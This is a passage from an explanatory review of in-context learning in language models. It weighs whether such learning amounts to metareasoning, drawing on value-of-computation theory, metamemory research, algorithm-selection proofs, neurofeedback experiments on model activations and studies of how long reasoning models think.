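The tasks are also narrow. Most have an answer of one or a few words and draw on something the model learned in training, such as vocabulary or geography. The ABA and ABB rules use arbitrary tokens, but the model only has to repeat one of them. These studies do not trace how a model estimates a numerical weight from 50 examples, as Claude 3 Opus did, or how it follows flipped labels against its prior associations. They also leave out models that write a long chain of thought before answering. In such models, the demonstrations can affect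 the answer through the text the model writes.

The trend Yin and Steinhardt found suggests that function-vector heads should matter even more in larger models. But anyone who had studied only the 70-million-parameter model would have thought induction heads equally important, and another mechanism could take over at sizes nobody has yet tested this way.

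## Does learning from a prompt count as reasoning about reasoning?

In-context learning is a result of learning to learn, but a single forward pass lacks most of what researchers mean by metareasoning. A person reading the prompt about sparrows and hammers might reason about whether the labels depend on what the words mean or on how many letters they have. They might then notice that both rules give "vep" for "chisel" and decide not to count letters, which is metareasoning because it is a decision about which thinking is worth doing.

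The answer depends partly on how we define metareasoning. Cox and Raja write in *Metareasoning* that the term is overloaded and has no agreed definition. Two older lines of work have shaped most of its uses, one about the time and effort that thinking takes and one about how people supervise their own memory.

### The value of a computation

The first line of work treats thinking as an action with costs and benefits. Later papers usually trace it to Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of computation. In notation close to that of De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, it is

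$$\mathrm{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a \mid b')\Big] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \mathrm{cost}(c).$$

Here $b$ is what the agent believes now, $b'$ is what it will believe after the computation $c$, and $U(a \mid b)$ is the expected value of action $a$ given belief $b$. A rational agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until no computation has a positive value, then acts.

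Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 5, and option B, which is worth 9 with probability 0.2 and 2.75 otherwise. B is worth 4 on average, so without further thought the agent should take A. If it first works out what B is worth, it will switch to B a fifth of the time and gain 4 when it does. If this computation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.3, the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it is worth doing. If it reduced the payoff by 0.9, it would not be. The computation would also be pointless if B could never be worth more than 5, because, like counting the letters in "chisel", it could not change the agent's choice.

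The calculation gets harder when computations depend on each other. Suppose that finding out about B takes two checks at 0.15 each, and that either check alone reveals nothing. An agent that looks only one step ahead will expect a loss of 0.15 from the first check and stop, although the two checks together are worth 0.5. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that such an agent may stop too early but never keeps computing when the best possible policy would stop.

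Metareasoning also takes time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources spent on planning a computation can't be used to carry it out. If deciding whether to investigate B lowers the payoff by 0.6, the agent would do better to take A at once.

### Monitoring and control

The other line of work comes from psychology. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object level, such as memorising a list of words, and a meta-level that supervises it. They use "monitoring" for the flow of information up to the meta-level about how the memorising is going, and "control" for the flow of instructions down to start, continue, change or stop. The meta-level needs a model of the object level for this, but the object level has no model of the meta-level.

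A student who decides that a word needs more study is doing both. People are not necessarily good at this. In one of Nelson's experiments, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled only 49% of the items.

Neither line of work is about learning from few examples, which *Doing more with less* (Griffiths, Callaway and colleagues, 2019) treats as a separate ability. It defines metareasoning as deciding how to allocate computation, and meta-learning as modelling the learning environment to make better use of limited data. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) adds that metareasoning saves time and effort within a task, whereas meta-learning makes it easier to acquire knowledge across tasks.

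These definitions suggest four tests for in-context learning: whether the model has learned to learn, whether it chooses among procedures based on evidence, whether it takes into account how much computation it uses, and whether it represents its own reasoning.

### Learning to learn

In-context learning passes this test easily. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, give the example of a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next one. The plain average is 14.3 cm. But suppose that mean lengths across species are centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals within a species vary with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best prediction is then

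$$\frac{10/3^2 + (16+12+15)/2^2}{1/3^2 + 3/2^2} \approx 13.8 \text{ cm}.$$

Binz and colleagues describe how to train a neural network on many such species until its predictions approach the best ones. The network can then handle a new species without further changes to its weights. This matches Brown and colleagues' description of an outer and an inner loop.

The biologist's improved prediction comes from knowledge about insects, and the calculation never refers to the biologist's own thinking. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes an early experiment on learning to learn in which monkeys chose between two new objects for six trials, and only one of the objects brought a reward. After many sets of objects, the monkeys learned to guess on the first trial, then stick with that object if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. This rule also refers only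 to objects and rewards. Wang mentions metareasoning separately, as something people do when time and computation are limited.

A proof about transformers makes the gap between the two abilities especially clear. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, studied a simplified transformer that sorts points into two classes. Each point has $d$ coordinates, but across all tasks the difference between the classes lies in the same $k$ directions. The transformer predicts the label of a new point $x_q$ from the sign of

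$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W x_q ,$$

where the $y_i$ are labels of +1 or −1 and $W$ is a matrix that training sets. After training on enough tasks, it needs a number of demonstrations roughly proportional to $k$. Any learner that has seen only the new task needs a number proportional to $d$. With 1,000 coordinates and 10 shared directions, that is about a hundredfold saving, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors.

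So this network is a nearly optimal meta-learner, but it performs the same multiplications on every prompt. It doesn't choose between procedures or decide when to stop. Learning to learn therefore doesn't require metareasoning, and the fact that language models have learned to learn is no evidence that they metareason.

### Choosing a procedure on evidence

A stronger argument for metareasoning comes from transformers that seem to pick a learning method to suit the prompt. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, call this in-context algorithm selection. One of their tests used linear regression with noisy outputs. Ridge regression is the right method here, but how strongly it should pull the estimated weights towards zero depends on the noise. With $d$ inputs, $N$ examples and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best strength is

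$$\lambda = \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{N}.$$

For 20 inputs and 20 examples, this gives 0.01 when $\sigma$ is 0.1, and 0.25 when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on prompts with both noise levels, without telling it which level a prompt had. After 20 examples, it came close to the best possible accuracy at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any single fixed strength. Transformers trained on only one level did well at that level and worse at the other. They also trained a transformer on a mix of regression and classification prompts. With 40 examples, it matched least squares on the regression prompts, and on the classification prompts it matched logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outputs.

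They also proved that transformers can have weights that select a method in either of two ways:

- **Test first.** The network checks whether all the outputs are 0 or 1. If so, it uses logistic regression, and otherwise least squares. A single attention layer with six heads can do the check.
- **Try and compare.** The network splits the demonstrations into two groups and runs several ridge regressions of different strengths on the first group. It then uses the one that best predicts the second group, or an average of the best few.

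This is the best case for calling in-context learning metareasoning. In both constructions, the network infers which procedure fits the examples before applying it to the new input. In "try and compare", some layers evaluate the results of earlier layers' computations, much as a meta-level would. Research on metareasoning also covers this kind of choice. Oh and Gobet describe 2017 work by Lieder and Griffiths that models how people learn to predict which way of thinking suits which problem.

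But the constructions don't show what trained transformers do, and Bai and colleagues leave the question of how the transformers they trained work internally to later research. Their results also have a simpler explanation. The best possible prediction for mixed noise levels is an average of ridge regressions, weighted by how likely each noise level is given the examples. A network could therefore estimate the noise and plug the estimate into one formula, and its answers would look as if it had selected a method. Concluding "use a ridge strength of 0.25" would then be the same as concluding "the noise is about 0.5", which is about the data rather than the network's own reasoning.

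The regression and classification results can be interpreted similarly, since whether the outputs are all 0 or 1 is also a fact about the task. In other cases, the prompt may not select the strategy. For example, in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, training alone determines the weighting between the memorising and generalising predictors.

### Weighing the cost of computation

An ordinary transformer can't spend less computation on an easy prediction than on a hard one within a forward pass. GPT-3 runs all its layers whether it is completing "2 + 2 =" or a riddle. Later tokens take slightly more computation, but only because there is more text to attend to. According to Cox and Raja, the most basic decision in classical metareasoning is whether to act or keep reasoning. A forward pass includes no such decision. Even in "try and compare", the network has run all the candidate regressions by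 the time it compares them, so choosing between them doesn't save any computation.

This is the best case against calling the ability metareasoning. There is also some evidence that the fixed amount of work affects how well models predict. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, trained transformers of four sizes on sequences from about 12,000 random processes built from shared parts. They could calculate the ideal Bayesian prediction exactly at each position in a sequence. The transformers matched it at the very start, departed from it while many processes were still possible, and approached it again once the sequence had made the process clear. All four sizes departed from it, though larger models did so less. Training on more short sequences made no significant difference.

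Gagnon and colleagues then built a predictor that can vary how much computation it uses. It guesses a process that fits the sequence so far, makes a prediction from it, repeats this several times and averages the results. With a transformer of 1.1 million parameters, more guesses gave better predictions, and five were enough to match a transformer of 6.3 million. With the largest transformer, however, the method did worse than the transformer alone. The experiment therefore supports the idea that uncertain predictions need more computation than a small network provides, but it doesn't show that a fixed amount of computation is always too little.

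A transformer could also ration a fixed total, as a student in a one-hour exam divides the hour between questions. It could devote more of its heads, or more of the limited space in its residual stream, to whatever matters most in a prompt. This would count as weighing gains against losses only if the division responded to what the network gives up elsewhere. The experiments on language models described so far did not measure that.

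Another reply is that training may have done the weighing in advance. According to Furcy's 1999 summary, Russell and Wefald emphasised in *Do the right thing* (1991) that an agent can compile its knowledge about decisions. A compiled rule leads to the same decisions faster, because the agent doesn't work through the reasons each time. For example, a chess player who has learned to think longer in sharp positions needn't calculate the value of each extra minute. This is a fair point about agents that can vary how long they think, but it doesn't help with the forward pass. The developers fixed the number of layers before training began, so there was no decision about when to stop that training could compile.

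### Representing one's own reasoning

Metareasoning in the psychologists' sense requires a model of one's own thinking. Cox and Raja give the example of Meta-AQUA, a program that clearly had one. It tried to explain unusual events in stories and recorded the decisions it made. When an explanation failed, another part of the program examined the record, identified why the reasoning had gone wrong and set goals for what to learn next.

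In a transformer, every layer after the first works on what earlier layers have computed. That can't be enough to count as reasoning about reasoning, because the same is true of any calculation with more than one stage. Information also moves only from earlier layers to later ones during a forward pass. A late layer that detects a mistake can change its own output, but it can't make an early layer run again. At the next position, the early layers can access what the late layers computed only through the token the model has just produced.

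Bai and colleagues' constructions therefore each have only part of what Nelson and Narens describe. "Test first" directs later steps but receives no information about how they are going. "Try and compare" evaluates completed steps and can discard the poor ones, but it can't change how the regressions are run.

The internal vectors that researchers have found in language models don't show that in-context learning is metareasoning. A function vector for antonyms encodes the task, but nobody has shown that it also encodes how the model is finding the antonym or how well this is going. Mesa-optimization would not show it either, because a network can reduce its error on the demonstrations by running gradient descent without representing that it is doing so.

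### When the model writes out its reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do two things that a single forward pass can't. It can vary the amount of computation, since after each token it can either continue or move on to the answer. It can also read its earlier reasoning, because the text carries the results of late layers back to the early ones. Given the prompt about animals and tools, such a model would be both learning from demonstrations and metareasoning if it wrote that the labels might depend on length, checked this against "trout", and then noted that both rules give the same answer for "chisel".

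Developers can train models to ration this kind of thinking. De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded a model for a chain of thought $z$ according to

$$R = \log \frac{p(y \mid z, x)}{p(y \mid x)} - \gamma\,\ell(z),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the right answer, $\ell(z)$ the number of tokens in the chain and $\gamma$ the price of a token. Suppose the price is 0.001. A chain of 500 tokens that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8 earns 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.89. If it raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.95, it earns 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45, and the model should have answered directly. As Oh and Gobet report, models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easier problems and longer ones for harder problems.

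The formula is a value of computation, but the training program calculates it, using the right answer. The finished model has access to neither the formula nor the answer. It has only learned to stop at about the right time, which is at most metareasoning in the compiled sense. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) also combines the two fields, using meta-learning to produce a recurrent network that selects its own computations. Learning to learn and metareasoning are therefore distinct abilities, but learning to learn can produce metareasoning.

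Without such training, models often misjudge how much reasoning a problem needs. In *When2Think* (2026), a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 wrote an average of 1,199 tokens on the easiest problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. A version trained to match its effort to the problem wrote 619 and got 95.8% right. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), models needed written-out thinking to count letters reliably. The amount of thinking grew with the number of letters, and the models had to repeat it on every trial. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models also fail to divide a limited amount of reasoning sensibly among several questions. Some of the extra reasoning only wastes tokens, but *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that long chains of reasoning are associated with models abandoning correct answers they had already reached. *Thinking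 Past the Answer* (2026) argues that making models more efficient would therefore not fix all such failures.

How well a person or model rations effort doesn't show whether they are metareasoning. The students who stopped studying when they knew only half the items were monitoring their own memory and acting on the result, though not very accurately. And because harder problems usually have more steps, a model that writes out every step will think longer about them without judging how much thinking they need.

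In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) analysed models that write an attempt, criticise it and try again. They proved that this reflection can bring exponential gains when it reliably locates early mistakes. When it doesn't, looking back at earlier attempts is in the long run no better than making independent ones. For example, if a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, about one in a million independent attempts will succeed. If the model could always find its first mistake, keep the steps before it and continue from there, it would need about 21 attempts on average.

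A model that locates its mistakes in this way is examining its own reasoning, or at least the part it has written down. But the text may not accurately record the computation that produced it. Nelson and Narens faced a similar problem with people's reports about their own minds. They compared introspection to a distorting telescope and treated the reports as data to be explained. Experiments on self-monitoring can test whether models have any reliable information about their own processing.

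Written-out reasoning therefore makes metareasoning possible for language models but doesn't guarantee it. This doesn't change the conclusion about GPT-3, which gave its few-shot answers directly, or about the small transformers trained on regression.

### Words and facts

Much of the dispute is about what "metareasoning" means. Two people could agree on every operation in "try and compare" and still disagree about whether it is metareasoning. Someone who counts any choice of procedure would say it is, while someone who follows Russell and Wefald would ask what computation the choice had saved. They could disagree in the same way about a trained habit of stopping early. No experiment can settle which definition to use, but the narrower one seems more useful here, because the broad one would include any program that checks whether its input is a number or a word before processing it.

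Other parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether a transformer that seems to select a method is evaluating its own procedures or only estimating a property of the data. If researchers could locate the separate regressions inside a network, they could damage one without changing the demonstrations. A network that compares the results of its procedures should then switch to another regression, while one that only estimates the noise should keep using the damaged one.

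Whether a reasoning model weighs the cost of thinking is also a factual question. To test it, researchers would have to keep the problem the same and change only the cost per token or the reward for a correct answer, both stated in the prompt. In the example with options A and B, raising the cost from 0.3 to 0.9 should stop the computation, even though B is no easier to evaluate. A model that has only learned to write more about harder problems would still do the computation. A model that shortened its reasoning only where the extra steps were unlikely to change its answer would be doing what Russell and Wefald described, though it could still be following a compiled rule.

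## Can models monitor and direct their own learning and reasoning?

Some language models learn faster after practising on related tasks in the same prompt, and some can predict or slightly shift their own activations. Most of these results have simpler explanations than the model supervising its own thinking. What a model does in one forward pass should also be considered separately from what it does when it writes out its reasoning.

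### Getting better at learning within one prompt

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model gets better at learning from demonstrations when its prompt contains several tasks in a row. They told OpenAI's text-davinci-002 about five machines. Each machine turned inputs between 0 and 100 into outputs using a different linear function with a little noise. For each machine, the model predicted five outputs in turn, without writing any reasoning, and saw the right answer after each one. The slopes varied around −2 and the intercepts around −100, values the researchers chose because the model at first expected positive outputs that rose with the input.

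The model's error fell with each further example of a machine and also from one machine to the next, but the effect of further examples was about 2.3 times as large. To find out what had changed, the researchers had the model generate a whole function before it saw any examples of the next machine. After two machines it generated lines with negative slopes, and after three the intercepts had moved towards −100, so the model had acquired a better prior.

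A better prior alone can speed up learning. A learner that already expects every intercept to be close to −100 can work out from the single example (50, −250) that the slope is about (−250 + 100)/50 = −3. A learner with no idea of the intercept needs a second example. Both can use the same method, and neither has to observe how well its own learning is going. The first learner's prior comes from the same kind of inference, applied to a family of tasks rather than a single task.

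To look for a change in method, the researchers used a gambling task. The model visited five casinos, each with two slot machines, and chose a machine ten times in each. Its prior improved here too. Before the first casino, it expected an average of 545 points from a machine, and by the end it expected 6.5, much closer to the true average of 0. The researchers then described its choices with a formula from research on human gamblers:

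$$P(\text{first machine}) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2 R + w_3 \frac{V}{T}\right).$$

Here $V$ is the difference between the machines' estimated rewards, $R$ is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and $T$ is the total uncertainty. The function $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. A gambler with a large $w_1$ sticks to the machine with the higher estimated reward, and one with a positive $w_2$ tends to try the less familiar machine. The model's $w_1$ rose from one casino to the next, while its $w_2$ started negative and moved slightly towards zero. After four casinos, the model did about as well as a method that always picks the machine with the better record.

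Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both the model's prior and its strategy had changed. But they calculated $V$ and $R$ from the rewards, not from the model's own expectations. A gambler who expects hundreds of points will see a payout of 4 as a reason to switch machines, while one who expects 6 will not. The same strategy could therefore produce different weights once the prior had changed, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate a change in strategy from a change in prior.

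In 2023, the smaller GPT-3 models, Falcon-40b and the Llama 2 models didn't show the effect with these functions, although another open model, mpt-30b, did. On 42 real-world datasets, text-davinci-002 improved mostly on its first prediction for each new task, partly because it had learned the range of the outputs.

### How a small transformer comes to infer the task

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, watched the circuits for this kind of inference form during training. Each prompt contained four items with labels and a fifth item for a two-layer transformer to label. There were three tasks, which gave the same items different labels. The fifth item never appeared among the first four, so the transformer couldn't copy its label and had to infer which task applied. With one attention head per layer, it went through three stages:

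| Stage | Accuracy | What the transformer used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Only the new item, which left it guessing among the three tasks |
| 2 | About 75% | The new item and the labels in the prompt, but not which item each label belonged to |
| 3 | 100% | Each item joined to its label in the first layer, and all the pairs together in the second |

The second stage works by elimination. In a simplified version with two tasks and $K$ items, each with its own label, the new item has two possible labels. If one of them is already in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be the other one. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the transformer has to guess. Its accuracy should then be

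$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

or 79% with eight items and 56% with 32. The accuracies that Minegishi and colleagues measured were almost exactly as predicted.

A circuit like this would also help explain why random labels hurt performance so little in the experiments by Min and colleagues. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the four items, accuracy on these prompts rose as the second stage began. In GPT-2 XL, they also found a pattern resembling the third stage. In early layers, labels attended to their own film reviews, and in later layers the end of the prompt attended to the labels. They did not intervene on attention in GPT-2 XL, so the circuit there may be different.

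In the third stage, the transformer infers the task perfectly in two fixed steps, neither of which evaluates how the inference is going. The cruder circuits in the earlier stages don't evaluate this either.

### Learning from rewards

In-context reinforcement learning means learning from a record of actions and rewards in the prompt. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to find a hidden reward on a five-by-five grid. The prompt contained a record of an exploration of the grid and a current position, and the transformer had to give the best next move from there. The tests put the reward in a new place and used new random vectors to represent the positions.

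The transformer did nearly as well as possible once the record contained one visit to the reward. In more than 60% of tests, it took a shortcut that had not been taken during exploration, compared with 2% for random moves. Q-learning, a standard method that gradually updates its estimate of what each action is worth, did much worse with the same records. The comparison somewhat favors the transformer, because it had already trained on many grids of the same shape.

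According to Fang and Rajan, the transformer stores intermediate results at the positions of earlier moves and retrieves them when it has to act, which differs from both standard approaches to reinforcement learning. This uses the forward pass efficiently, but the transformer didn't direct its own learning. A separate exploration program had chosen which moves to record, so the transformer never had to decide what to find out next. The casino task did require such decisions, though only between two machines.

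### Reporting an internal state

In neurofeedback, a person sees a score computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the technique to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They picked a direction in a model's activations, took sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, and labelled each one 1 or 0 according to where the model's activations for that sentence fell along the direction. The model saw some of these labelled sentences and had to label a new one.

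Llama 3.1 8B got better at this with more examples. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and worst when the direction accounted for little of the variation in its activations. It also did much worse than an ideal observer of those activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what goes on inside them.

However, the labels depend on the sentences, so a model could learn to predict them from the text alone. If "I helped my neighbour" has the label 1 and "I stole her bicycle" has the label 0, a reader can label "I lied to my boss" without access to any activations. Li and colleagues say they don't claim to have found metacognitive abilities beyond those in ordinary in-context learning.

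*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, February 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by reading alone. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B factual questions, often after a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. They define a "belief" as an internal representation, here of Paris or New York, that guides the model's answer. To measure how dominant a belief was, they copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate prompt, had the model describe what the activations represented, and counted how often the description named the city.

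The models then had to predict these scores. Each prompt contained 30 questions labelled low, middle or high, and the model gave a label for a new question. It was right 42% to 54% of the time, depending on the model and the belief, where random guessing would give 33%. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran two tests to rule out simple pattern matching:

- **Predicting the other model.** On questions where the two models' scores differed, each predicted its own scores better than the other model's. Patterns in the questions would not obviously favour a model's own scores.
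- **Changing the state but not the text.** The researchers inserted a representation of the false answer into Gemma while it read a question. The share of questions for which it rated that belief "high" rose from 17% to 47%. Inserting an unrelated belief changed little.

The predictions therefore depend on the model's internal state as well as on the prompt, but this does not amount to monitoring. The scores came from earlier runs in which the model had reasoned about the question and answered it, so the model was predicting a state rather than observing it. The inserted representation may also have acted like a more prominent mention of New York in the question. If questions with a prominent false answer tended to have the label "high", the model could respond to that prominence without representing its own thinking. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that confirming a separate monitoring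 mechanism would require an analysis of how the models make these predictions.

In another test, which involved written reasoning, they told Llama whether to trust the user or its own knowledge when the two conflicted, then measured the conflict by how strongly the model represented both answers at once. When told to trust the user, it gave the user's false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When told to trust itself, it did so in 11% and 7%. It therefore followed the instruction more often when the conflict was stronger, as a model that monitors conflict would. But a model can also write "the user says New York, but it is Paris" and then respond to that sentence, in which case the signal of conflict comes from its own text.

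### Changing an internal state

Li and colleagues also asked models to shift their activations towards a given label. The models did this when they wrote the sentence themselves. The shift was much smaller, but still present, when the researchers supplied the sentence.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) point out that a model can produce the first result just by writing a sentence like the examples with that label. They suspect the second result has a similar cause. A model preparing to write something kind may carry traces of that plan in its activations, even if the researchers replace its sentence with another.

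In their own test, Aoki and colleagues had a model repeat one sentence 50 times. After each repetition the model saw a score from 0 to 100, which it was told only to maximise. The score measured, for example, how positive the sentence looked in the model's activations, and in other sessions the researchers reversed it. A model that controlled its activations should move them in opposite directions in the two cases. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference of this kind in 45 of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure. They concluded that the models had no reliable control, because the effects were small and inconsistent. But 45 is far more than chance would explain after that correction, and some of the models may have had a little control.

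*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) largely reconciled the two studies. Models first wrote freely to raise or lower a score computed from either their own activations or another model's. On a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole normal range, Gemma 4 31B moved its own score by 24 points in 20 turns. It moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it had no advantage with its own activations. At least part of its success must have come from learning which sentences scored well.

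They then fixed the sentence for ten models and compared real scores with random ones. If $r$ is the average reading from the activations, the effect is

$$\big(r_{\text{real}}^{\max} - r_{\text{random}}^{\max}\big) - \big(r_{\text{real}}^{\min} - r_{\text{random}}^{\min}\big),$$

where "max" and "min" are the instructions to raise or lower the score. Suppose real scores push the reading 3 points higher than random scores do under "max", and 1.2 points higher under "min". Most of that push has nothing to do with the goal, and only the difference of 1.8 counts as control. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B showed an effect of 1.8 points, Qwen3.6-27B one of 1.1 and Gemma 4 31B one of 0.4. In the other seven models, the effect was at most 0.2 points in either direction.

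The models generated no text in this test, so any control took place as they processed the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently under the two instructions. They don't know how the effect arises, and they leave open whether it counts as introspection. The result is the best evidence so far that a few models can influence their own activations in pursuit of a goal, but the influence is tiny, and nothing suggests that they use it to reason better.

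### Deciding how long to reason

Models that write out their reasoning can also control how long it gets. In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that these models do this badly because they lack metacognition. They say the models have no counterpart to Nelson and Narens's meta-level, and that generating one token after another makes self-monitoring hard. They list three symptoms: reasoning whose length doesn't suit the problem, mistakes that persist, and unwarranted changes of approach.

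Their remedy is a second language model that acts as the meta-level. It rates the difficulty of the problem and chooses a strategy, and the system limits the reasoning accordingly. When words such as "wait" become frequent, the second model checks the latest steps and inserts advice into the first model's text. The table shows the average number of tokens that two reasoning models from DeepSeek used with and without this help.

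| Problems | 14B model alone | With Meta-R1 | 32B model alone | With Meta-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2,129 | 691 | 875 | 651 |
| MATH500 (harder) | 3,844 | 2,903 | 3,543 | 2,535 |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 11,099 | 7,899 | 9,347 | 6,720 |

These figures don't fit the claim that reasoning models fail to adapt the length of their reasoning to difficulty. Without Meta-R1, the smaller model wrote about five times as much on competition problems as on school problems, and the larger one nearly 11 times as much. The smaller model did waste many tokens on easy problems, where Meta-R1 cut its token use by 68%. But Meta-R1 cut the larger model's token use by 26 to 28% on all three sets, with slightly higher accuracy, so that model seems to have reasoned too long in general rather than misjudged which sets were hard.

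Averages over whole problem sets can't show whether a model judges individual problems well, and harder problems take more steps whether or not the model judges their difficulty. But these averages do show that the model varies how much it writes.

The improvement with Meta-R1 is also weak evidence that the original models did not monitor themselves, since a model that does could still benefit from a separate supervisor. A model can learn to use fewer tokens without one. Dong and colleagues compared Meta-R1 with S-GRPO, which trains a single model to stop earlier. S-GRPO cut the 14B model's reasoning to 724 tokens on school problems and 6,712 on competition problems, with no loss of accuracy on either.

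### Choosing experiments

A model can also be good at choosing computations that run outside it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. For comparison, the researchers used the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts they recruited.

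The efficiency multiplier compares the computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The models wrote at length between experiments, so the result reflects extended written reasoning and the use of outside feedback, and doesn't show what a forward pass can do.

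Running an experiment has little value if the researcher can already predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The models' error is now about halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the smallest error that random variation allows.

The models were worse than the experts at judging how far to trust a result. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models also depended on clear feedback. On four of the problems, given without the scoring program, Opus 5.0 built its own tests in almost every run, but its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54.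 With so few problems, that drop was not statistically significant.

TasteVal mostly measures how well models choose experiments, which is different from how well they manage their own reasoning. The 40-hour limit covered only the experiments, so the models could spend time thinking between them without lowering their score, within an overall limit of 120 hours. They had little reason to limit their thinking, and a high multiplier doesn't show that they could.

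In one variation, the researchers made Opus 5.0, already at its highest reasoning setting, keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for abandoning an experiment, and its efficiency was 1.38 times as high. If that gain is real, the model had previously been stopping too early, even though it faced no penalty for thinking longer. But the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

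## What must a mechanistic explanation cover, and why is it hard to give?

A mechanistic explanation of in-context learning has to describe how a model gets from the demonstrations in its prompt to an answer, in enough detail to predict the effects of altering the model. Saying that the model predicts the next token is not enough, because this describes only its training objective and the form of its output, which very different procedures could fit. Researchers have found parts of the procedure for simple tasks. But a full explanation is hard to give because other parts of the model can often do the same job as the ones they found, several explanations can pass the same tests, and outsiders mostly can't inspect the leading models.

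### An objective and a format, but not a procedure

A next-token predictor is any function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. Examples include a table of how often each word follows each other word, and a program that fits a line to the numbers in a prompt and writes out its estimate digit by digit.

A network can switch procedures while its objective stays the same, as Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain transformer did during training. Someone who knew only the objective couldn't have told which procedure the transformer was using at a given point.

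AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a network that must complete a case note about a bat farmer with a cough. The network could guess "fever" simply because the word often occurs with "cough". The author argues that a network which keeps getting more accurate must at some point build a theory of the disease. This argument is about what would lower the error, but the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues showed that training doesn't always reach the lowest-error solution. To find out which procedure a network uses, researchers have to look inside it or test it on inputs for which the candidate procedures give different outputs.

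### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the hardware that carries them out. For a trained network, "hardware" here means the attention heads, MLPs and weights rather than the chips they run on.

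The main accounts of in-context learning mostly describe it at different levels, so they don't necessarily conflict. The Bayesian account describes the best prediction, the gradient descent account describes a series of steps, and the accounts based on induction heads and function vectors describe components. For example, a transformer could give the best Bayesian answer to a regression problem by taking gradient steps, with one attention layer for each step.

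Accounts on the same level can conflict. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, describe a disagreement over how transformers do linear regression. Early papers pointed to gradient descent, and later work pointed to faster methods such as Newton's. For the earlier demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the least-squares weight is 10/5. Newton's method can approximate the division by starting with a guess $z$ for 1/5 and repeatedly replacing it with

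$$z' = z\,(2 - 5z).$$

If $z$ starts at 0.1, the successive predictions for an input of 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. Both methods approach the right answer, 6, so a deep network's final output would be nearly the same with either one. Researchers could tell the methods apart by their intermediate results, if they can find those in the activations.

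### The objective as history

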